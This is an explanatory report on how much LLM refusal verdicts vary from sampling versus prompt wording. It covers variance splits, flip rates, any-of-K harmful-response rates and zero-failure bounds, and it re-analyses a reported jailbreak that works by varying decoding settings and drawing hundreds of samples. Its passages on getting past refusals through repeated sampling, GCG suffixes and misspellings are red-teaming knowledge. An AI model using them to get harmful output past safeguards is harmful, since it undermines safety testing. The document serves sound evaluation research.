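# How much refusal variability comes from sampling and how much from changes to the prompt

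## How sampling and wording each make refusals vary

Developers of chat assistants train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon. To check the result, safety testers send a model a set of harmful requests. A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, labels each response "refuse" or "comply", or in some studies "partial". The share of responses labeled "refuse" is the model's refusal rate on that set.

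Verdicts vary for two reasons. Most assistants choose their words partly at random, so an assistant may refuse a request and then answer the identical request a minute later. A typo, a run of capitals or a paraphrase can also shift the odds of a refusal, even though the meaning stays the same. A version of a request that differs only in this way is a wording variant. If a tester sends each variant once and the verdict changes, they can't tell whether random sampling or the wording caused the change.

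Sampling alone can change whether current commercial models refuse a prompt. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, at the settings ordinary users get. Whenever a model refused a prompt from the benign or controversial part of the pool, Jordan sent the identical prompt four more times, which produced 18,072 conversations across 4,518 pairs of model and prompt. In 399 pairs, about 9%, the new responses included at least one refusal and at least one non-refusal, counting only verdicts on which two judge models agreed. Four repeats can often fail to reveal variation, because a prompt that is refused 95% of the time will still be refused four times in a row about 81% of the time.

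### From token scores to text

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary based on the prompt and the text it has written so far. A decoding setting is the rule for using those scores to choose the next token.

The best-known part of that rule is the temperature, $T$. It turns the scores $s_i$ into probabilities like this:

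$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at $T=1$ are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Changing $T$ changes the gaps between these probabilities but not their order. The top token's probability rises to 0.87 at $T=0.5$ and falls to 0.51 at $T=2$.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With the three tokens above at $T=1$ and a threshold of 0.9, the first two add up to 0.91, so the third cannot be sampled and the most likely token's probability rises to 0.73.

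Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token instead of sampling. Users usually request it by setting the temperature to 0, since the formula gives that token a probability approaching 1 as $T$ approaches 0.

When a model samples its responses at random, a seed fixes the random draws. The seed is the starting number for the computer's random-number generator, and in principle the same prompt, setting and seed give the same text again. A new seed gives a repeated sample, meaning another response to the same prompt under the same setting. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls a fixed seed a brittle remedy for noise because it works only on the exact same model. The response it lets the tester repeat is also still a single random draw, which may well be unusual.

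### A refusal as an event with a probability

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Add up that product over every response that would earn the verdict "refuse", and the sum is the refusal probability of the prompt:

$$p(x) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{refusals}} \; \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on cutting refusals of harmless requests, computes this sum directly, but only over a short list of stock refusal phrases. There are far too many possible refusals to list, so most testers estimate $p$ by sampling repeatedly and counting refusals. The value of $p$ is specific to one exact prompt and decoding setting, and a single verdict is one random draw that comes out as "refuse" with probability $p$.

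The first few sampled tokens tend to largely determine whether a model refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, sent 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They then forced the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, to begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%, so even a model without safety training mostly continues a refusal once it has begun.

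Newer models also tend to start their refusals the same way. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of the 91 greedy refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful prompts shared a single opening. They also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven models at the last token of the prompt, before the response began. Given one prompt that would get a greedy refusal and one that wouldn't, the classifiers ranked the first higher more than 99% of the time. So the prompt sets the odds of a refusal before the model starts writing. Wording affects those odds because changing even one character changes the tokens the model reads, which can change every score that follows. Sampling acts after that. When the researchers raised the temperature to 2, 43% of samples on prompts with a greedy refusal departed from the greedy opening within four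 tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening, and the rest refused in other words.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the visible response, so sampling can affect a refusal at either stage. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts on four open models, and then five final responses from each chain. An automatic evaluator scored every response between 0 (no compliance) and 1. Scores varied much less among responses from the same chain than among all responses to the same prompt. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation with the chain fixed was 0.003, so nearly all the random variation came from which chain the model wrote. In one distilled DeepSeek model, the first sentence of the chain could largely determine whether the model complied. For one prompt,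 two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs each. This variation still counts as sampling because the prompt never changed, but the sampled text that determines a refusal can come hundreds of tokens before the refusal itself.

Language models need not decide whether to refuse in their first few tokens. Two training methods from late 2026 were designed to change this, and for both, success was measured by how far the trained model's token probabilities differ from the base model's at each position. In *SAVeR²* (2026), the difference on safety prompts stays large well beyond the opening tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment first, and the differences produced by safety training are concentrated around a decision token at the end of that assessment.

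### Three different things called a sampling effect

Papers use "sampling" for at least three things, and an argument about one often borrows numbers from another.

When a tester changes only the seed, the probability of refusal stays the same, but whether the model refuses can vary by chance from one run to the next.

Changing a sampling setting, such as temperature, changes the refusal probability itself. Suppose that in the three-token example the leading token opens a refusal and the other two open an answer. The refusal probability is then 0.87 at $T=0.5$, 0.67 at $T=1$ and 0.51 at $T=2$, and none of this difference is due to chance. In this respect, a new temperature is more like a new wording than a new seed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also separates temperature from repeat runs. It treats temperature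 as a fixed factor that the tester chooses, and prompt variants and repeat runs as random draws that average out as their number grows.

Even at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy and involves no random sampling, the same prompt sometimes yields different text on different runs because of the hardware and software that run the model. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware nondeterminism as a source of variability separate from the sampling method.

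In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B with five seeds at each of four temperatures. The flip rate, meaning the share of prompts whose verdict changed at least once, was 5.1% across the five runs at temperature 0, 23.6% across the five at temperature 1, and 27.3% across all 20 runs. Only the 23.6% comes close to measuring chance at an ordinary fixed setting, and it still includes some inconsistency from the judge. The 27.3% combines chance with the effect of changes in temperature, and it covers four times as many runs, which gives verdicts more opportunities to change.

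### Splitting the variance for one request

Take one request and a set of wording variants of it. Pick a variant at random, draw one response at a fixed decoding setting, and write 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. If variant $w$ has refusal probability $p_w$, the law of total variance splits the variance of that single verdict into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{verdict}) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_w(p_w)}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\text{E}_w\big[\,p_w(1-p_w)\,\big]}_{\text{decoding}}$$

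The wording variance measures how much the refusal probability differs between variants. The decoding variance measures how much the outcome varies between samples of the same variant. For a variant with refusal probability $p$, this variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half and is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. The formula averages this over the variants.

Wang, like Miller (2024) in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same identity for capability tests, with different questions in place of different wordings. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how much prompt changes affect models, starts from a three-part version that separates item difficulty, the effect of the prompt and variation between runs. It then reports a simpler two-part split and describes the prompt share in that split as an upper bound.

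Here is the sum for an invented request with four wordings.

| Wording | Refusal probability $p$ | Squared distance from the mean | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.160 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.106 | 0.248 |
| Mean | 0.775 | 0.038 | 0.136 |

The wording variance is 0.038 and the decoding variance is 0.136, for a total of 0.174. Wording accounts for only 22% of the total, even though D's refusal probability is less than half of A's, because the formula describes the variance of a single verdict, and a single verdict drawn with $p=0.8$ is noisy.

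Testing each wording only once can make sampling noise look like an effect of wording. A tester who sends all four wordings once each will get verdicts that differ 69% of the time, and may well conclude that the model is sensitive to wording. But a tester who sends wording C four times will also get verdicts that differ 59% of the time. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about creative writing tasks in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. In their data, variation between repeated runs of one model on one prompt made up 10 to 34% of the variance, enough for noise in single samples to be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

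A change of wording can raise both the wording part and the sampling part of the variance. In the example, wording D supplies 69% of the squared distances and 45% of the coin-toss variance, because it moves the refusal probability towards one half, where the coin-toss variance is largest. The 22% wording share also depends on the set of variants. If a milder edit that leaves the refusal probability at 0.80 replaces D, the share falls below 4%. Anyone who quotes a share therefore has to say which variants went into it, and the variants have to be versions of the same request. Messing requires them to hold the task, the inserted content and the answer format constant, since otherwise the wording share would also include differences in what the prompt asks for.

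### What greedy decoding does to the split

If the same model instead answers the same four wordings with greedy decoding, and returns each wording's majority verdict, it refuses A, B and C every time and complies with D every time. The refusal probabilities are then 1, 1, 1 and 0, so every $p(1-p)$ is zero. The wording variance is 0.188, which is 100% of the total variance.

Greedy decoding increases the wording variance almost fivefold without any change to the model, because it rounds each refusal probability to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. This removes the real difference between A and C and widens the difference between C and D to 1. The total variance rises only slightly, from 0.174 to 0.188.

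In Miller's general example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Going to temperature 0 rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which removes the variance from sampling but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The rounding can also shift the average. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean score rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Wang measured a weaker form of the same tradeoff on a code-reasoning test. Differences between questions contributed more variance than sampling at temperature 0.2 and less at 0.8, while the total was similar at both.

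The share of variability due to wording therefore means little without the decoding setting. For example, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which compares models' answers to questions about culture, measures seed noise over ten seeds with a single wording, but measures wording effects over 30 variants at temperature 0. Each figure is valid for its own setting, and the temperature-0 figure is the right one for anyone who deploys a model with greedy decoding. But because the settings differ, the two figures aren't parts of one total.

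The simplifying assumption that greedy output matches the majority verdict can be false. Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token, but several less likely tokens may together be more probable and lead to the opposite verdict. Suppose the first token is "I" with probability 0.40, "Sure" with 0.35 and "Here" with 0.25, and that "I" always leads to a refusal while the other two always lead to an answer. The greedy response is then a refusal, but 60% of samples at that setting comply.

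*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) reports this kind of mismatch on code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each temperature. Under truly deterministic decoding, the chance of success at temperature 0 can only be 0 or 1. The paper describes a common group of easy questions on which the greedy answer is wrong but slight randomness gives a fairly high success rate. Those are capability tasks, and refusals may well show less of this mismatch because their openings are so uniform. In the experiments by Howard and colleagues, on prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, 91.9% of samples at temperature 2 were still refusals, averaged over seven models and three datasets. Even so, for between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, at least one of ten samples was a coherent response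 that didn't refuse.

### One verdict and a whole benchmark

The variances so far describe a single verdict. Published results are usually refusal rates over hundreds of requests, and the balance between sampling and wording can be completely different for those rates.

The variation from sampling averages out over many requests. Draws for different requests are independent, so with one response to each of $n$ requests, decoding contributes a variance to the refusal rate equal to the average per-request decoding variance divided by $n$. For 400 requests like the one in the table, this is $0.136/400$, or a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points.

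What happens to the wording part depends on how the edits act across requests. If each request has its own variant, and a variant that lowers the refusal probability for one request says nothing about the next, the wording effects average out as well, and the standard deviation from both sources together is still only 2.1 points. Often, though, a tester applies one edit to the whole benchmark, such as putting every request in capitals or inside the same template. Part of the effect may then push all the requests in the same direction. For a fixed set of requests, the variance of the refusal rate becomes

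$$\text{Var}(\text{rate}) = V_{\text{shared}} + \frac{V_{\text{own}} + V_{\text{decoding}}}{n}$$

where $V_{\text{shared}}$ is the variance of the push common to all requests and $V_{\text{own}}$ is the rest of the wording variance, peculiar to each request.

The shared part can be tiny for any one request and still account for most of the variance in a benchmark's refusal rate. If its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, a variance of 0.0009, it makes up about half a percent of the variance of a single verdict in the four-wording example, too little to notice in individual requests. But it makes up two thirds of the variance of the refusal rate over 400 requests, and about 95% over 4,000.

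Miller describes a similar problem with test questions that share a source. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, the standard error was about three times as large once the calculation accounted for the shared passages. Using more passages would reduce that error, and testing more edits likewise reduces the error from a shared wording effect. Repeating the same edited prompts shrinks only the decoding term, and adding more requests does not change $V_{\text{shared}}$.

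## The same harmful request, repeated across seeds and temperatures

The most direct way to measure decoding variance is to send the same prompt repeatedly. Larsen does this on a larger scale than the Llama figures quoted earlier suggest. The 876 prompts come from two standard collections of harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, with no jailbreak text added. In the October 2026 version, four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), producing 70,080 responses. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each response "refuse", "partial" or "comply".

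Larsen summarizes each prompt with a Safety Stability Index, which is the share of its responses that got the most common label:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of responses with label $c$, and $N$ is the total number of responses. Twenty refusals out of 20 give an index of 1. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, for an index of 0.5. Larsen counts a prompt as unstable if its index is below 0.8. Over all 20 runs, between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model. The flip rate was higher, at 18% to 28%, because even one label out of 20 that differs from the rest counts as a flip.

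### Which flips come from chance

The pooled flip rates, like the earlier Llama figures, reflect both chance and the effect of changing the temperature. Larsen also computed the flip rate separately at each temperature for all four models.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
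| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Within each temperature column, the flips come from chance, apart from some inconsistency in the judge and, at temperature 0, small numerical differences between runs. The last column can also include flips that involve no chance, such as when a model always refuses a prompt at temperature 0 and always answers it at temperature 1.0.

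The 20 runs include the five at temperature 1.0, so every prompt that flipped among those five is also counted in the last column. For Llama, the other 15 runs added only 3.7 percentage points, or about 32 prompts. For Qwen 3, they added 9.3 points, or about 80 prompts. We can't tell from the flip rates alone how many of these extra flips come from the temperature changes and how many from the larger number of runs.

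A short formula gives the effect of the number of runs. If a prompt has refusal probability $p$ and the only verdicts are "refuse" and "comply", the chance of seeing both in $n$ runs is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With a refusal probability of $p = 0.95$, the chance of a flip is 23% in five runs and 64% in 20. With $p = 0.99$, it is 5% in five runs, 18% in 20 and 63% in 100. Given enough runs, every prompt flips unless its refusal probability is exactly 0 or 1. A flip rate therefore means little without the number of runs, and flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

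In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used many more runs. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each at temperature 1.0, and measured the any-of-K rate, which is the share of requests that got at least one harmful response in K tries. This rate reached 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B, compared with 1.6% and 0.3% when the models gave one greedy response to each request. The ranking of models also depended on K. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but to more of them beyond 1,000 samples.

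A model can refuse almost every time and still have a 74% any-of-K rate. If each try at a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, 10,000 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Judge errors can inflate the rate in the same way. If the judge wrongly labels one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, a model that never complies would also have a 63% any-of-K rate over 10,000 tries.

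The flip rate also depends on the number of labels. Averaged over the four models, the pooled flip rate in Larsen's data was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when "partial" counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. So more than half of the prompts that flipped drew only refusals and partial answers.

### Where the unstable prompts are

Instability varied widely by category. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, with a mean index of 0.568. The share was 22% for hacking and 20% for misinformation, and none of the 15 prompts about self-harm was unstable. Larsen suggests that models have clear training on self-harm but are uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful at all. That seems plausible, although keyword matching is an imprecise way to sort prompts and some categories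 are small.

Copyright requests make up 13% of the prompts, and a benchmark without them would probably give a noticeably lower flip rate for the same models at the same settings.

Larsen also found that, within each model, prompts with more compliance were less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions. The models refuse most prompts nearly every time, so those prompts have an index near 1 and a compliance rate near 0. A prompt that gets any compliance usually gets a mix of compliance and refusal, which lowers its index.

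The compliant responses were also concentrated, with 454 of 3,504 model-prompt pairs producing at least one in 20 runs. Larsen estimated that the median pair in this group would take two tries to produce one, a compliance rate of about one half. For most of these pairs, then, compliance was more than a rare exception to reliable refusal.

### How far to trust a single response

Larsen tested how often a single response from Llama 3.1 8B gets the label that the model's responses to that prompt usually get. Larsen used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and treated the majority label over the five seeds at each temperature as correct.

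| Responses per prompt | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

Larsen aims for agreement above 97% and recommends one response per prompt with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones. For tests that pool several temperatures, Larsen recommends ten responses per prompt.

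These agreement figures are probably too high, because the response being checked is also one of the five that decide the majority. The chance that one of five responses matches their majority label is the stability index for those five, so the first row of the table is the mean index again, computed with a different judge. A prompt with a 50% chance of refusal has no usual label, but a single response to it will still match the majority of its own five runs 69% of the time on average.

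For the same reason, the majority of all five responses matches the reference label 100% of the time by construction, so the data can't show that five are enough at temperature 1.0. If a model refuses a prompt 60% of the time, the majority of five fresh responses will be a refusal only 68% of the time. Prompts with refusal rates this close to 50% need far more than five runs, and testers may do better to report the estimated refusal probability than a single label.

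### Why the overall refusal rate barely moves

An earlier benchmark, *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), seems to show the opposite. It tested 56 models on 440 unsafe instructions, with one response per instruction and usually at temperature 0.7. To check whether one response was enough, the researchers ran the whole set three times on 26 open models, and concluded that random sampling caused no significant variation in refusals. Rerunning six models with greedy decoding changed the share of instructions they fulfilled by between −3 and +5 percentage points.

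Both results can hold at once, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that 20% of Larsen's 876 prompts are pure coin flips and that the model always gives the same verdict on the rest. Each run then contains 175 coin flips, and the number of refusals among them has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{175 \times 0.25} \approx 6.6$$

That is about 0.8% of 876, so the refusal rate varies by only about 0.8 points between runs. Any two runs would disagree on about 88 prompts, but similar numbers would switch in each direction. Over five runs the flip rate would be about 19%, close to the 19.4% that Larsen's four models averaged at temperature 1.0.

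Larsen's data also allow a check that doesn't treat verdicts as pure coin flips. At temperature 1.0, Llama had the highest flip rate in the table and a mean index of 0.926, so on average 7.4% of a prompt's responses differed from its most common label. If one verdict in five differs from the rest, the usual estimate of the variance is 0.2, and if two differ, it is 0.3. Both are no larger than the share of verdicts that differ (0.2 and 0.4), and merging three labels into two can't raise that share. The estimated decoding variance therefore averages at most 0.074 per prompt, so the standard deviation of the refusal rate over 876 prompts is at most 0.9 points.

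The flip rate can rise while the average compliance rate falls. Between temperature 0 and temperature 1.0, the average flip rate rose from 7.8% to 19.4%, but the share of responses labeled "comply" was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that some responses there were too incoherent to count as help.

The greedy comparison in SORRY-Bench should be interpreted differently from the three repeats because it changes the decoding setting, not just the seed. With 440 instructions, the 20% coin-flip mixture gives the fulfillment rate a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and it would be only 2.4 points if every instruction were a coin flip. Vicuna 7B, one of the six models, fulfilled 32% of the instructions at temperature 0.7 and 37% with greedy decoding. That gap is large enough that greedy decoding probably changed how often this model complied, although the differences for the two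 Llama 3 models were only one point.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used the same 440 instructions and reached a more worrying conclusion. They tested two small open models before and after fine-tuning them (training them further) on harmless instructions. They judged that five runs of one model at temperature 0.7 varied enough that a researcher's conclusion could depend on which run they happened to use. Results generally varied more after fine-tuning.

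Part of this disagreement is about how to measure spread. Fraser and colleagues plot the lowest and highest of five runs, which are typically about 2.3 standard deviations apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.1 points looks negligible in SORRY-Bench's terms, but would appear in Fraser and colleagues' plots as a band about 2.5 points wide.

Their most extreme example also includes randomness from training. After four rounds of fine-tuning on one dataset, a small Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of instructions, depending on the training seed. The five results therefore come from five different models, and the nine-point gap combines differences between those models with noise from sampling their responses.

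Whether a point or two matters depends on the number of prompts and on what is being compared. With 100 prompts, the mixture in which 20% are coin flips gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points for one refusal rate and 3.2 points for the difference between two. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Rerunning a condition moved the gap between the harmful and harmless refusal rates by 1 to 6 points. With one run per model, a study of that size can't rank models that are two points apart.

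### Counting failures over many repeats

Reliability engineers run a component many times under stress and count how often it fails. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats model responses in the same way. For a given model, prompt and temperature, each response is a trial that fails with some probability $p$. The number of failures $k$ in $N$ responses then follows the binomial distribution:

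$$P(k) = \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

The natural estimate of $p$ is $k/N$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. If the true failure probability is 5%, the standard error is 4.9 points with 20 responses and 2.2 points with 100.

The formula assumes the responses are independent. Broadwater presents this as a practical approximation, because conditions on a shared server could affect several responses at once and make the standard error too small.

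Pooling prompts creates a bigger problem. In the main experiment, each model answered 90 prompts 100 times at temperature 0, for 9,000 responses, and Gemma 3N failed 19.5% of the time. If those were 9,000 independent trials, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points. But if some prompts always fail and the rest never do, there are effectively only 90 trials for predicting the failure rate on new prompts of the same kind, and the standard error is 4.2 points. Repeating the same 90 prompts more times would not reduce it. When comparing temperatures, Broadwater accounts for this by resampling whole prompts to compute intervals.

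Broadwater used 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, reasoning that failures are more common at higher temperatures and so take fewer samples to find. Larsen instead recommends more samples at higher temperatures, but for a different purpose. Larsen wants the correct majority label for each prompt, while Broadwater wants to find failures and estimate how often they occur. However, Broadwater's comparison of four models mostly did not show the expected rise in failures. With equal numbers of responses at each temperature, the failure rate stayed roughly level for three models and fell for GPT-OSS-20B, from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

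"Failure" in this work is much broader than giving harmful help. It covers every response that the judge doesn't label safe and coherent, including gibberish. It also covers any response to a harmful prompt that lacks an explicit refusal, even if the content is harmless. Broadwater reports how the comparison between two models depends on this choice:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
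|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

More than three quarters of GPT-OSS-20B's failures under the broadest definition are gibberish, so subtracting these failure rates from 100% doesn't give a refusal rate.

Broadwater compares these rates with a conventional benchmark score based on three responses per prompt at temperature 0. The two models had almost the same benchmark score, 0.978 for Gemma 3N and 0.989 for GPT-OSS-20B, but Gemma 3N failed two and a half times as often over 100 responses under the broadest definition of failure. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hid a real difference in reliability.

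The number of responses can't fully explain the difference between the two measurements. An average over three responses per prompt is noisier than an average over 100, but it has the same expected value. The benchmark gives 1 for a safe response, 0.5 for one without an explicit refusal and 0 for anything else. Scoring the 100-response data this way gives about 0.88 for Gemma 3N and 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B. The Gemma 3N result is 10 points below its reported benchmark score, while sampling noise over three responses to each of 90 prompts would have a standard deviation of less than 2 points.

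A companion paper, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), supports this reading. It reports failure rates on the three-response test of 7% to 11% for three models and 31.9% for the fourth. So three responses per prompt were enough to distinguish one model from the others once the results were expressed as failure rates.

Raising the number of responses per prompt from three to 100 did lower the share of prompts with no failures for all four models. Like the flip rate, this share depends on the number of runs, and it would keep falling if the runs continued.

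### What zero failures rule out

A spotless record still leaves room for failures that haven't happened yet. If a prompt has failure probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean responses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of trials without a failure needed to bound the failure rate: 29 for a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

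The approximation is poor for very small samples. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% for five clean responses, 14% for 20 and 3% for 100. If a model refuses a prompt with all five seeds, as happened for most prompts in Larsen's study, we can rule out only compliance probabilities above 45%.

The bound also depends on what the trials were. A hundred clean responses to one prompt bound the failure rate for that prompt only. If 100 prompts are a random sample from some source and each gets one clean response, the same 3% bound applies to the average failure rate over that source, but a particular prompt could still fail half the time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) documents how AI developers mix these units in published results. One OpenAI result covers repeated attempts at a single task, while one from Anthropic counts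 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used directly as $n$ in the formula. A reported 0% without a count is even less useful, because 4 failures in 1,000 also round to 0%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result favors one failure rate over another twice as high. Suppose that 520 prompts, the size of the full AdvBench set, produce no harmful response. This result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A clean result of this size is therefore good evidence about fairly common failures but almost none about rare ones. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials, so near-duplicate prompts would weaken the evidence.

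### Why repeats of one wording give no wording share

Larsen's 876 prompts ask for different things, so the differences between them are not wording variance. Each request appears in only one wording, so the repeats measure only the decoding variance for that wording. If Llama's average decoding variance at temperature 1.0 is 0.074, the upper limit worked out above, and is similar for other wordings, then a wording variance of 0.01 would make up 12% of the total and a wording variance of 0.1 would make up 57%, and the data don't show which is closer. The repeated runs by Broadwater and by Angell and colleagues also used unchanged prompts, so they don't measure wording variance either.

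SORRY-Bench includes rewordings but collects one response to each. Xie and colleagues rewrote all 440 instructions in 20 ways, one of which added misspellings, and tested eight models on the results. Misspellings changed the share of fulfilled instructions by at most 2 percentage points for five models and raised it by 5, 8 and 12 points for the other three.

Repeated runs of fixed prompts help separate chance from real effects in these numbers. If noise is about 1.1 points per run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A change of one or two points could easily be chance, while a change of 8 or 12 points is almost certainly due to the misspellings. This reasoning applies only to the average effect over all 440 instructions, not to any single instruction.

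## Decoding settings reported as a jailbreak, and the re-analysis of that result

The number of tries can also distort comparisons between decoding settings. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reported that varying the decoding settings alone made open models give harmful responses far more often. On that reading, changing the temperature works much like a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, usually by rewriting the prompt.

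Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, repeated the experiment with enough samples to separate the effect of a setting from that of sampling many times. They found that most of the reported gain depends on the repeated sampling. Other researchers still cite the original result without that qualification. Howard and colleagues, for example, write in their July 2026 paper that prior work shows varying settings such as temperature is enough to substantially raise the rate of harmful responses.

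### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. The same judge model assessed both methods, but they had very different numbers of chances to succeed.

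For GCG, the researchers ran 500 search steps on each prompt and then drew one response to the final version. For their own method, they left the prompt unchanged and drew eight responses at each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. When Chouldechova and colleagues used the judge for both steps, the success rate was only modestly higher. So the 89% is roughly the share of prompts for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded.

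The 31% is a one-shot rate, meaning the expected share of requests that get a harmful response when each is tried once. The 89% is an any-of-K rate, with K equal to 392. Many papers call both rates the "attack success rate". Some call the any-of-K rate "Top-1", which other papers use for the success rate of the single best jailbreak.

The gap between the two kinds of rate can be enormous. Suppose that each response to a prompt has probability $p$ of being harmful, independently of the others. All $K$ responses are harmless with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one harmful response is

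$$P(\text{at least one in } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If a prompt yields a harmful response with probability $p = 0.01$ on each try, the chance of at least one harmful response in $K = 392$ tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Even if the prompt yields a harmful response only once in 565 tries on average, that chance is still 50%.

In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, $p$ can differ between settings. If it is $p_s$ at setting $s$, the chance of at least one harmful response is

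$$1-\prod_{s=1}^{49}(1-p_s)^8$$

The any-of-392 rate can be the same whether or not the choice of setting matters. A prompt with a 30% chance of success at one setting and no chance at the other 48 succeeds 94% of the time by this measure. So does a prompt with a 0.7% chance at every setting, where the choice of setting makes no difference.

### Forty-nine samples at every setting

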